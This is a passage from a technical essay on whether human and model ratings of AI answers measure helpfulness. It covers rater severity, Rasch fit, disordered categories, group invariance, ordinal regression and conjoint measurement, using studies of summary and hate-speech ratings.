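Centrality affects how far apart a rater's thresholds are, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also estimate separate thresholds for each rater. If an excellent answer is at 2 logits, and item difficulty and severity are 0, a rater with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 gives it the top category 21% of the time. A rater with thresholds at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 does so 77% of the time. Widely spaced thresholds are therefore a sign of centrality. The paper at one point describes central raters' thresholds as compressed, but its index treats wide spacing as centrality,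 which matches this arithmetic.

### Correcting ratings of summaries for severity

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this model to OpenAI's published ratings of news summaries. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models, from human writers and from a rule that copied each article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For summaries scored by at least two raters, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

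Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters, rater 10, also showed strong centrality.

Before the correction, the model with the highest average rating was T5, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. The paper reports the change only as a change in rank because the original ratings are in points and the corrected scores are in logits. It concludes that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

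That explanation is hard to reconcile with the way OpenAI collected the ratings. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered all 19 scores with little effect on their order. Part of the change also appeared before the correction, when the researchers fitted a model with no rater terms and the leading human-feedback model moved from third place to second. Converting points to logits stretches differences near the ends of a scale, which can change the order of averages when many ratings are 7s, as they were here.

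The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source of summaries, because they couldn't estimate a version that included all the sources. A Rasch model determines only differences, so each fit needs its own zero point, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers linked these zero points. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, a panel of strict raters will look average, and the correction will miss their strictness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that the scoring method can change a ranking, but not that the corrected ranking is correct.

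The model also measures severity relative to the other raters, so its estimates can't show who is right. Most raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Only the three severe raters' scores didn't cluster at the top of the scale. These raters may have been too harsh or may have noticed faults that the others missed, and the estimates would be the same in both cases. Before adjusting scores for a rater's severity, a developer should have someone check a sample of the low ratings against the articles.

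If that check finds no missed faults, a steady difference in severity does little harm, since the model can subtract it. Centrality, where a rater gives almost every answer the same score, as the psychiatrists' expert C did, is harder to correct afterwards. The developer has to retrain that rater and collect new ratings.

### Whether the ratings fit the model

Subtracting severity makes sense only if a rater is about equally strict with every answer. Fit statistics test this by comparing each rating with the one the model predicts. For the lenient rater in the earlier example, the model predicts an average rating of 3.2 for the answer, with a variance of 0.61. If that rater gives it a 1, the rating is 2.2 below the prediction, and the square of that difference divided by the variance is about 8.

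*Fit diagnosis*, a guide from the makers of the Rasch program Winsteps, describes two ways of averaging these values. Outfit is their plain average, while infit gives more weight to ratings with a larger variance. Both should be close to 1. If the values for the rater's nine other ratings average 1, the single surprising rating raises outfit to 1.7.

Linacre considers infit and outfit mean-square values between 0.5 and 1.5 productive for measurement in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* objects that neither this range nor another popular set of cutoffs seems to be based on simulations. A developer can run its own simulations by generating ratings that follow the Rasch model exactly, with the same number of raters and answers as in the real data, and checking how far the mean-squares differ from 1.

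High values point to erratic ratings, or to a rater who is judging something else. Low values can also be a warning. Under the model, ratings should show some random disagreement, so raters who match too closely don't fit it. Linacre notes that values below 0.5 may come with misleadingly high reliability, and Wright's *Diagnosing Misfit* (1991) links unusually low values for a judge to "apparent unanimity" and lists collusion as a possible cause. Keeping the three closest ratings, as HelpSteer2 does, would probably lower these values by removing some of the random disagreement.

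Specialists disagree about what to do when ratings fit the model badly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, follow the Rasch tradition, which keeps the model and treats poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the attribute. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, change the model instead. They consider it unrealistic to assume, as the standard version does, that all raters are equally consistent and that severity stays constant. In their version, a rater can be stricter with one subject than with another, the previous subject can influence the next score, and a rater's ability to tell subjects apart can change during a session.

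The more flexible model may describe raters better, and it could show that people mark down an ordinary answer after reading an excellent one. But it allows each rater a particular bias toward each answer, so the difference between two answers depends on who rated them. The simple model is attractive partly because it avoids this. A developer who wants comparisons that hold for any rater should read the ratings that fit the simple model worst and ask the raters about them before removing anyone.

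### Whether the categories are in order

Each step up the scale should require more of the attribute than the step before, so the thresholds in the Rasch model should rise. On a three-category scale with thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer at 0 logits has a 58% probability of being rated in the middle category. If the thresholds are reversed, to 1 and −1, that probability falls to 16%, and the middle category is never the most likely choice for any answer.

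Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds despite high agreement. Their raters were nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which rated the hatefulness of social media comments rather than the helpfulness of answers. The models answered ten questions about each comment, most of them with five categories. One question was whether the comment calls for violence against a group, with responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Krippendorff's alpha for this question was 0.758, yet its thresholds had no consistent order. The thresholds were also disordered for the questions about dehumanization and genocide, but they were in the right order for those about sentiment and respect.

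Raters can agree closely and still produce disordered thresholds if they treat a five-category question as yes-or-no. They might all choose "strongly agree" for an open call to violence and "strongly disagree" for nearly everything else. Alpha would be high, but the three categories in between wouldn't mark increasing amounts of violence. An average rating near the middle would then mean that raters were split, not that the comment was moderately violent.

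However, Sachdeva and Boudol calculated alpha from 70 comments and the thresholds from 5,990, so the exact combination of results might not hold in either set alone. Their general conclusion, that agreement can't establish that a rating scale works, doesn't depend on that combination.

Human raters have had similar trouble with these questions. The comments come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which 11,143 people labeled. To improve the scale for human ratings, researchers reduced the violence question from five categories to two. Human raters' alpha for violence was 0.697 on the 70 comments, so here too agreement was fairly high on a question whose original categories needed fixing.

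#### When to merge categories

Merging neighboring categories is the usual remedy for disordered thresholds, but specialists disagree about when it is necessary. Linacre (1991), in *Step Disordering and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds*, argues that disorder does not matter if the scale makes conceptual sense, because a category that covers a narrow range can produce it. The makers of Winsteps, in *Andrich Thresholds*, recommend merging only if someone wants to claim that each category in turn becomes the most likely one as the attribute increases. A developer that describes a 2 as "partially helpful" and a 3 as "mostly helpful" comes close to making that claim, but one that uses only the corrected scores may not need to merge categories.

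Both positions still require answers in higher categories to have more of the attribute on average, which ordered thresholds don't guarantee. *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* gives an example in which someone accidentally swaps the two lowest levels of a seven-level scale. The thresholds still rise steadily, from −2.08 to 2.86. But the people in the lowest category have an average position of −1.97, higher than the −2.18 of those in the next one, and the lowest category also fits badly.

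For a helpfulness scale, a developer should check both the thresholds and the average θ of the answers in each category. If the average doesn't rise from one category to the next, the category descriptions are wrong or raters don't understand them, and the developer should rewrite them. If the average rises but two thresholds are out of order, merging categories is reasonable when the developer wants to interpret each one. *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds* recommends at least ten ratings in every category before drawing conclusions, and cautions that each merger loses information.

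### Whether raters treat questions and groups alike

A rater can be strict on one question and lenient on another. Analysts test for this by adding a term to the model for each combination of rater and question. If a rater's terms are all close to zero, one severity describes that rater on every question. A larger term may mean that the rater understands that question differently from other raters.

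Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values they had estimated from human ratings, then looked for such differences in the nine models. Of the 90 combinations, 30 differed significantly from zero, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than ten. The models were more likely than expected to apply the overall label of hate speech, but generally less likely to call comments dehumanizing, violent or genocidal.

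About 88% of both people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the severe questions more literally. They also suspect that safety training leads models to label any negative language near a mention of a targeted group as hate speech. Individual comments fit the first explanation, but the study didn't test either one.

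This test needs several items, but HelpSteer has only one question about helpfulness. In the eczema example, analysts could instead sort the answers by whether they mainly inform, reassure or give steps, and test whether each rater scores one type unusually high. The averages would not reveal a problem, but the scores for each combination of rater and answer type would clearly show the three readings of helpfulness.

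It would be a mistake to subtract these differences as if they were errors, because the rater who looks for support isn't trying to measure how informative an answer is. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and comparing how ratings of different qualities correlate in different groups. If people understand the question differently, the developer should revise it, perhaps by asking about information, support and practical steps separately. If they understand it the same way but want different things, the developer may have a reason to personalize its model.

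#### Testing invariance across groups and conditions

Rasch's condition that comparisons hold whichever raters and items are involved is usually called invariance, and it also applies to groups. One group's answers may really be better than another's, so a difference between their averages doesn't show that invariance has failed. Analysts therefore compare answers at the same level of the attribute. Doctors who are 0.5 logits stricter than other raters on every prompt show ordinary severity. But if they are as strict as other raters on travel plans and 1 logit stricter on medical advice, the scale works differently for the two kinds of prompt.

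Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether the models were equally strict about comments aimed at 14 groups of people. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models found hatefulness more readily than expected in comments about Muslims, and most found it less readily in comments about gay people. These expectations come from human ratings, so the test can't show whether the models were oversensitive to some comments or people underrated them.

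Reversing the first eight questions, so that the one about genocide came first instead of eighth, made four of the nine models significantly stricter about giving the more hateful rating. For the most affected model, the odds of choosing the higher category fell by a factor of 1.84. If that model had chosen the higher category 50% of the time before, it would now choose it about 35% of the time, so the paper's description of the change as roughly half as likely is true only of the odds.

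The right response depends on what caused the difference. If it is an order effect, the developer should keep the order fixed or randomize it, and shouldn't compare old scores with new ones if the order has changed. If the difference is between groups, the developer should read the answers that produced it. If raters read the question in an unintended way, the developer can rewrite it. But if one group knows something relevant, such as a danger in the medical advice, correcting for the difference would remove valid information.

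### What a good fit leaves unproved

A 2026 study of news summaries shows how much can remain hidden when the usual figures look good. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight people, three of them experts and five crowd workers, with 17 fairly small language models. Both panels rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each panel separately:

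| Result | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of standardized residuals (ideally 1) | 1.015 | 1.031 |
| Reliability of the summaries' scores | 0.859 | 0.948 |
| Correlation with the other panel's scores | 0.372 | 0.372 |

Each panel's ratings fitted the model well and distinguished reliably between summaries, but the two panels' scores correlated at only 0.372. Random error explains little of this disagreement, because the standard correction for it, dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises the correlation only to about 0.41. The panels were evidently measuring partly different things, and neither panel's own diagnostics showed this.

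The people on the panel may also have judged quality in different ways. In Cong and colleagues' study, scores from only the seven larger models had a rank correlation of 0.408 with those of all eight people, but 0.688 with those of the three experts alone. Using fewer raters normally adds error, which should lower the correlation, so the increase suggests that the experts and crowd workers ranked the summaries differently, even though the statistical model for all eight people fitted well overall. A developer should therefore fit the statistical model to each group of raters separately and compare the results, as well as checking the fit for everyone together.

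Cong and colleagues also checked which ratings were still far from their statistical model's predictions after it had accounted for quality, severity and the difficulty of each dimension. The size of these differences for each combination of summary and dimension correlated at only 0.145 between people and AI raters. The AI raters had large differences more often than people when judging consistency (74.7% of cases against 50.8%), but less often when judging coherence (34.8% against 57.3%). A single overall correlation would have hidden this pattern. However, the analysis couldn't reveal disordered categories because its software forced the thresholds to rise from one category to the next.

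Few teams can repeat even this much with existing data. Cong and colleagues found that public summarization datasets with repeated ratings and identifiable raters are extremely rare. If a dataset contains only average scores, nobody can estimate how severe each rater is or test whether raters read the question alike. Publishing each rating with an anonymous code for its rater would make both possible.

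Even with complete data, a Rasch model can detect only differences between raters, questions or groups. Like the ICC, it counts a preference that all the raters share as part of the answer's score. If an answer's helpfulness is 1 logit and the raters' shared preference for long answers adds 0.8, its score will be 1.8, even if the ratings fit the model and the thresholds are in order.

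## Checking that equal steps mean equal differences

Ordered thresholds show that an answer must be more helpful to earn a 4 than a 3, and more helpful to earn a 3 than a 2. They don't show whether the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4, which developers rely on whenever they average ratings.

### Agreement after renumbering the categories

To see whether an agreement coefficient contains any evidence about spacing, we can change the numbers on the categories and recalculate it. Take the two raters from the earlier example, who scored four answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 4. Keep every category they chose, but make the top one worth 10 instead of 5:

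| Coefficient | Top category worth 5 | Top category worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Unweighted kappa depends only on whether two ratings match, so it would stay the same even if someone shuffled the numbers assigned to the categories. The ordinal version of alpha, which Elangovan and colleagues list as suitable for ordered ratings, bases the distance between two categories on how many ratings lie between them, so it stays the same under any renumbering that keeps the order. Neither coefficient can support one spacing over another, since all spacings give the same value.

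Weighted kappa and the ICC do change with the spacing between ratings, but only because the analyst has to choose a spacing before calculating them. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written continuations of texts from 1 to 5, and their linearly weighted kappa was 0.324. The paper justifies the weights by pointing out that 1 against 3 is a larger disagreement than 1 against 2. This follows from the order of the categories. But linear weights also assume that the disagreement is exactly twice as large, and that 1 against 2 is as large a disagreement as 4 against 5. Neither assumption follows from the order.

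If raters agree on every answer and the ratings vary at all, every coefficient in the table equals 1, however the rating categories are numbered. Perfect agreement therefore can't show whether equal steps on the scale mean equal differences in helpfulness or honesty.

### A ranking that depends on the top category

Renumbering the top category can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of two models, even when raters agree perfectly. Suppose raters score four answers from each of two systems from 1 to 5, and they all agree on every score. System A gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, and system B gets 2, 2, 2 and 5. System A has the higher average, 3 to 2.75. But if the top category counts as 10 instead of 5, system B has the higher average, 4 to 3, even though the raters' choices haven't changed.

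The systems tie if the top category, 5, is counted as 6, which makes the step from 4 to 5 twice as large as the others. That spacing is plausible, since a 5 might mean that the answer solved the user's problem, while the lower categories describe different ways of falling short. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the averages would stay the same.

A developer can check whether a ranking could reverse in this way by comparing the share of each system's ratings at or above each category. All of system A's ratings are at least 3, compared with a quarter of system B's, but a quarter of system B's ratings are 5 and none of system A's are. Each system leads at one of these categories, so the order of their averages depends on how the categories are spaced. If one system led or tied at every category, its average could never fall below the other's, whatever numbers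 were assigned to the categories, as long as they stayed in order. This check requires the number of ratings in each category, which readers can't recover from a published mean and standard deviation.

### The argument against averaging

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, analyze the averaging of ratings with utility theory, which uses numbers to represent how much people value outcomes. They treat a system's average rating as an estimate of the value a rater can expect from one of its texts, and ask when these estimates match the rater's real preference between systems.

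One condition is that the steps on the scale are equal, which they consider impossible to verify. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using such scales treated them as interval scales, and only one justified doing so. Standardizing each rater's scores, by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, doesn't make unequal steps equal. It multiplies every step by the same factor, so a step twice as large as the next one stays twice as large.

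Even equal steps may not be enough, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater privately values texts from 0 to 5 and rounds up to choose a category. Every text from system X is worth 2.9 and gets a 3. Half the texts from system Y are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. System X is better on average, 2.9 against 2.6, but system Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that ratings reverse the order of two systems whenever the real gap between them, here 0.3, is smaller than the difference in how much rounding adds to each system's average, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

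Rounding can reverse the order of two systems only if the gap between them is less than one category, but new systems often improve on old ones by less than that. The danger is probably smaller than the example suggests, because if both systems produce texts of widely varying quality, rounding will add about half a category to each and leave the gap between them about the same.

Averaging across raters also requires them to use the scale alike. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier that raters meet this requirement if they all agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same values. A machine translation project can come close to this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. But nobody can supply the best possible story, or probably the best possible travel plan.

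#### An experiment with stories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested averaging ratings on stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. Ninety crowdworkers read stories for five prompts each, rated them from 1 to 5, and estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, and human writers to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The percentages matched all five expectations, while the average ratings matched only two.

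This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the leads, 0.32 and 0.24 points, weren't statistically significant, and the largest model scored 0.39 points higher than people. Unequal steps could explain these three mismatches, but so could noise. The paper dismisses noise because its tests had a power of nearly 1, meaning that they would almost always detect effects of the size observed, but that is hard to reconcile with two such effects missing significance.

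Asking for percentages doesn't establish equal steps either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their method estimates how likely a preference is but not how large it is. For tasks with clear best and worst outcomes, they recommend rating on a continuous scale. Such a scale removes most of the rounding, but a rater can still treat the move from 90 to 100 as larger than the move from 50 to 60.

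### Why averages often work anyway

In 2016, the annual machine translation competition WMT tried averaging ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that the resulting rankings correlated strongly with those from direct comparisons of translations, and the competition adopted the method the next year.

Arithmetic partly explains why averages hold up. Two sets of numbers in the same order usually correlate closely. If raters use five categories equally often, numbering them 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 gives scores that correlate at 0.89 with the usual 1 to 5. When one system is far ahead, it will stay ahead under most reasonable numberings. The numbering is most likely to change which system scores higher when the lead is small, or when one system has more top ratings and also more poor ones. The WMT result comes from a task with reference translations, so it is weaker evidence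 about helpfulness ratings.

Another defense is that statistical methods for interval data tolerate some unevenness in the steps. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether this tolerance justifies treating the total of several related questions as an interval score. But researchers largely agree that it doesn't justify treating a single question that way. That applies to HelpSteer's helpfulness question, because averaging three people's responses doesn't turn it into several questions.

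### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression compares systems without assigning fixed distances to the categories. In its most common form, it gives the odds that a rating is above category k:

log(P(above k) / P(k or below)) = η − τ_k

η is the system's position, and τ_k is a threshold that the analyst estimates from the ratings. The model allows unequal distances between thresholds, as does the many-facet Rasch model, which compares neighboring categories instead. Suppose the threshold between 3 and 4 is at 0 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is at 2. A system at 0 gets at least a 4 in 50% of ratings and a 5 in 12%. For a system at 1, the figures are 73% and 27%. Renumbering the categories does not change these percentages.

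Syiem and Velloso argue for this method in research on human-computer interaction. They point out that we could replace the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. With those labels, system B from the reversal example would lead by 11.75 to 7. Rank-based tests avoid the problem but are less sensitive, and some still assume a spacing. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts each person's two ratings and then ranks the differences, so a change from 1 to 3 counts for more than a change from 4 to 5. In a random sample of 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024, Syiem and Velloso counted 61 uses of that test and only ten of the regression they recommend.

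Two studies suggest that conclusions can depend on whether the analysis treats ratings as interval or ordinal data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used simulations to show that ordinal models are better at detecting small differences between text-generating systems, especially when ratings vary widely. In an example from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), the conventional analysis strongly favored one of two films, while an ordinal model that fitted the ratings much better strongly favored the other.

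An invented example shows how this can happen even when the thresholds are evenly spaced. Suppose the thresholds between ratings are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on the underlying scale, so every answer above 4.5 is rated 5. On this scale, a steady system's answers average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic system's answers average 5 with a standard deviation of 4. The steady system gets the higher average rating, 4.3 against 3.7, because the erratic system's best answers can't be rated above 5.

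*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this criticism to language model leaderboards, which routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data. It cites earlier research on such reversals and adds that collecting more data can't correct them. Software is no longer much of an obstacle to fitting ordinal models, since Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) published a tutorial that uses free tools.

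But ordinal regression also makes assumptions. The erratic system ranks higher only if its quality follows a bell curve far into the top category, and the ratings can't confirm this because they don't distinguish between answers in that category. The basic model also assumes that a better system does better at every boundary. Systems A and B violate this, since A does better at the boundary between 2 and 3, while B does better at the boundary between 4 and 5. A developer who finds such a pattern should report it, because a single number for each system would hide that B gives both the worst answers and the best one.

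### Getting distances from disagreement

In 1927, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to derive distances from how often people choose one thing over another. In his model, each answer makes an impression that varies around a fixed value, and the rater picks whichever answer makes the stronger impression at that moment. Answers that are close together often swap places, while answers that are far apart rarely do. If all impressions vary independently and by the same amount, the normal curve converts the share of choices into a distance:

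| Share preferring the better answer | Distance between the answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1 |
| 98% | 2.1 |
| 100% | No finite value |

The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. The model is testable because its distances have to add up. If 69% of raters prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, each gap is half a unit, so A should be 1 unit above C and 84% of raters should prefer A to C. If only 75% do, the answers don't fit on this scale.

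This test checks whether the distances add up, but it provides little evidence about which curve is right. The Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve predicts 83% instead of 84%. Distinguishing the two would take roughly 10,000 comparisons of A and C, even if we knew the other two percentages exactly.

Unanimous choices give only a minimum distance. If all 100 raters prefer A to C, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of similar raters would, which puts A at least 1.9 units ahead. A researcher can estimate the distance itself by adding an answer of intermediate quality. If 84% prefer A to the new answer and 84% prefer the new answer to C, each gap is 1 unit, so A is 2 units ahead of C. HelpSteer2-Preference makes such calculations harder by filtering out contested pairs and near-ties, which removes much of the disagreement needed to calculate distances.

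The method also assumes that raters are equally uncertain about every pair. Suppose 84% of careful raters prefer one eczema answer to another, but only 60% of hurried raters do. The distance between the same two answers is then 1 unit for the first group and 0.25 for the second. If carelessness shrinks every distance by the same factor, equal distances still mean equal differences in helpfulness. But if raters find medical advice harder to judge than travel plans, an 84% preference between medical answers reflects a larger difference in helpfulness than the same preference between travel plans.

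A more basic problem is that a difference can be easy to notice without being important. If two eczema answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the one without it. Thurstone's method would place the two answers very far apart, although a patient would benefit equally from both.

### Getting equal steps from order alone

Conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, applies when two factors jointly produce something that people can put in order. It doesn't need raters to disagree. Suppose a researcher writes nine versions of the eczema advice, combining three levels of correctness (C1, C2 and C3, from worst to best) with three levels of clarity (K1, K2 and K3). Raters then decide which versions are more helpful.

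The hypothesis is that correctness and clarity add up. If so, there are numbers f for correctness and g for clarity such that one version is at least as helpful as another exactly when its sum f + g is at least as large. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains two conditions that the order must meet. Under single cancellation, if C3 is more helpful than C2 at one level of clarity, it can't be less helpful at another. Double cancellation involves three comparisons. Writing ≥ for "at least as helpful as":

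- If (C1, K2) ≥ (C2, K1)
- and (C2, K3) ≥ (C3, K2),
- then (C1, K3) ≥ (C3, K1).

The first line means that improving clarity from K1 to K2 is worth at least as much as improving correctness from C1 to C2. The second means the same for the next step up. Two steps of clarity must then be worth at least as much as two steps of correctness. The proof takes three lines:

1. If the factors add up, the first comparison gives f₁ + g₂ ≥ f₂ + g₁, and the second gives f₂ + g₃ ≥ f₃ + g₂.
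2. Adding them gives f₁ + g₂ + f₂ + g₃ ≥ f₂ + g₁ + f₃ + g₂.
3. Both sides contain f₂ and g₂, and cancelling them leaves f₁ + g₃ ≥ f₃ + g₁, which is the third comparison.

Helpfulness could easily fail this test. Raters might accept a few missing treatments in exchange for clearer writing, and then a few more. But they could still prefer a muddled answer with the right treatments to a very clear one that recommends something harmful. The researcher could not reproduce those judgments by assigning numbers to correctness and clarity, however they renumbered the rating scale.

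Renumbering the ratings removes some apparent interactions. If helpfulness is correctness multiplied by clarity, clear writing adds more to a correct answer than to a less correct one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ranking of answers still passes the check. This doesn't work if the worst level of correctness is worth zero, because clarity then makes no difference at that level but does at the others.

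#### How order produces a unit

Suppose raters find that C1 in clear writing is exactly as helpful as C2 in muddled writing, and that C2 in clear writing is exactly as helpful as C3 in muddled writing. The same improvement in clarity makes up for both the step from C1 to C2 and the step from C2 to C3, so the two steps are equal if the factors' effects on helpfulness add together. The researcher can check the rating scale against these steps. If raters give the clear versions of C1, C2 and C3 a 1, a 2 and a 4, the move from 2 to 4 on the scale represents the same difference in helpfulness as the move from 1 to 2.

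The two raters in the renumbering example form a similar pattern, with strictness in place of clarity. The strict rater gives the second answer the same rating that the lenient rater gives the first, gives the third the same rating that the lenient rater gives the second, and so on. If strictness and quality combine by addition, the four answers are equally spaced in quality. But two raters can't show that the factors combine this way, because double cancellation needs at least three levels of each factor and two raters give only two levels of strictness.

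If there are enough levels, and some technical conditions rule out gaps and infinitely large differences, Luce and Tukey's theorem gives both factors interval scales with a shared unit. Passing a small test is weak evidence, because raters who decided the three comparisons by coin toss would violate double cancellation only a quarter of the time. A grid with five levels of each factor contains 100 sets of three comparisons, so a test on it is much harder to pass by chance.

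Random error can also produce violations even when the values underlying the ratings add up, so researchers need statistical tests that allow for it. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter points out that researchers can sample an AI system's response to the same test question thousands of times and estimate its probability of success almost exactly. Human raters remember what they have read, so a study of them would have to combine many people's judgments instead. The chapter also warns that deleting enough items can make almost any data pass, even noise. A passing result shows that some attribute has a quantitative structure, but not that the attribute is helpfulness.

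### Whether fitting a Rasch model establishes equal units

Few researchers run these tests. Many instead fit a Rasch model and treat its logits as equal units. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval*, an article on a Rasch measurement site, calls the model "the necessary and sufficient means" of turning ordinal counts into linear measures.

The argument for this view is that the Rasch model has the same additive structure as conjoint measurement. Borsboom and Mellenbergh present it as a probabilistic version of that theory, since its curves for different questions are parallel. This means all questions share one unit. More flexible models give each question its own slope. If correctness questions separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than coherence questions do, the same difference in quality changes the log-odds more on correctness questions,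 so the two kinds of question no longer share a unit.

Critics reply that the model's fit doesn't depend on those units. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, cites an argument by Andrew Kyngdon that a good fit may indicate only order. For example, answers at 0, 1 and 2 logits are equally spaced. If we raise e to each of these numbers, the positions become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, with steps of 1.7 and 4.7. If we also rewrite the model to use ratios instead of differences, it predicts the same ratings, so we can't use any data to choose between the two versions.

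This objection is weaker than it may seem, because we could also record e raised to each length and multiply where we now add. We don't conclude from this that lengths have only an order, because laying rods end to end gives adding lengths a physical meaning. Adding logits of helpfulness has no comparable meaning unless the ratings also pass a test such as double cancellation.

#### Units that depend on error

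Michell's point that the model gets its distances from error leads to what he calls the Rasch paradox. Suppose 73% of raters prefer one answer to another, which puts the answers 1 logit apart. After better training, the raters make fewer mistakes, and 99.3% prefer the first answer. The distance is now 5 logits, although neither answer has changed. Reducing error should improve a measurement, but if the raters made no errors at all, the model could no longer calculate the distances.

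Heene quotes a reply from the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma, who says the error-free model reaches a lower level of measurement because it ignores information about distances within each interval. Heene objects that this assumes the distances exist, which is the point in dispute. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that the paradox is genuine and argues that conjoint measurement has a significant role alongside item response models.

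Training may stretch some distances more than others, which would change the ratios between them. For example, training on medical facts would probably stretch the distances between eczema answers more than those between travel plans. The change from 1 logit to 5 wouldn't be a serious problem if training multiplied every distance by five, because an interval scale can have any unit and a gap twice as large as another would still be twice as large.

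The psychologist Norman Cliff raised almost the opposite concern. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes his view that the evidence for interval scales is "not compelling because of the amount of error involved". The two objections are compatible, because error makes it hard to check whether distances add up, but the Rasch model provides no distances without some error.

The two sides disagree less about what a good fit shows. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), which defends the model against Kyngdon, concedes that fitting it doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale, but maintains that it could in principle. Heene proposes checking whether ratings satisfy the cancellation conditions once researchers control for error, as they should if the attribute is a quantity.

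Until someone runs that test, a developer whose ratings fit a Rasch model can say that one answer's odds of passing a category boundary are 2.7 times another's, and can use this to predict new ratings from similar raters. But the developer can't say that equal gaps in logits are equal differences in helpfulness.

### Testing ratings of AI answers

No one appears to have published a test of double cancellation on ratings of AI answers. In the closest work, Sachdeva and Boudol studied ratings of social media comments but didn't test cancellation, while the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains how to run the test on AI systems and shows results from 50 language models on 100 benchmark questions. Sorting the models by score and the questions by difficulty produces a rough triangle of correct answers, as an additive structure would. But these are right-or-wrong results rather than ratings, and a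 triangle can also appear when the models and questions can only be put in order.

A developer could run such a test at modest cost. Five levels of correctness and five of clarity give 25 versions of an answer. The informative comparisons are the 100 pairs in which one version is more correct and the other is clearer. With 100 raters per pair at $0.50 per judgment, the total is $5,000, the same as for the small rating project described earlier. The percentage of raters preferring a version would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so close comparisons would need more raters. The hardest part would probably be writing the 25 versions, because removing a treatment from the eczema advice also makes it shorter and often easier to follow.

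## Checking helpfulness ratings against what helps people

The checks so far compare ratings with other ratings. They can show that raters share a standard and use the scale the same way, but an answer about eczema that every rater gives a 4 might still fail to improve a patient's skin. To claim that its ratings reflect helpfulness, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings.

### Four kinds of validity evidence

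Textbooks on psychological testing usually divide evidence of validity into four kinds:

| Evidence | What it requires | Example for helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The question and guidelines cover what the attribute includes, and little else | Raters consider whether a patient could follow the eczema advice, and ignore neat formatting |
| Convergent | Ratings rise and fall with other measures of the same attribute | Users ask fewer follow-up questions after highly rated answers |
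| Discriminant | Ratings don't follow measures of other attributes too closely | An accurate answer to the wrong question gets a low rating |
| Criterion | Ratings predict an outcome that people care about | Patients who follow the higher-rated advice have fewer flare-ups |

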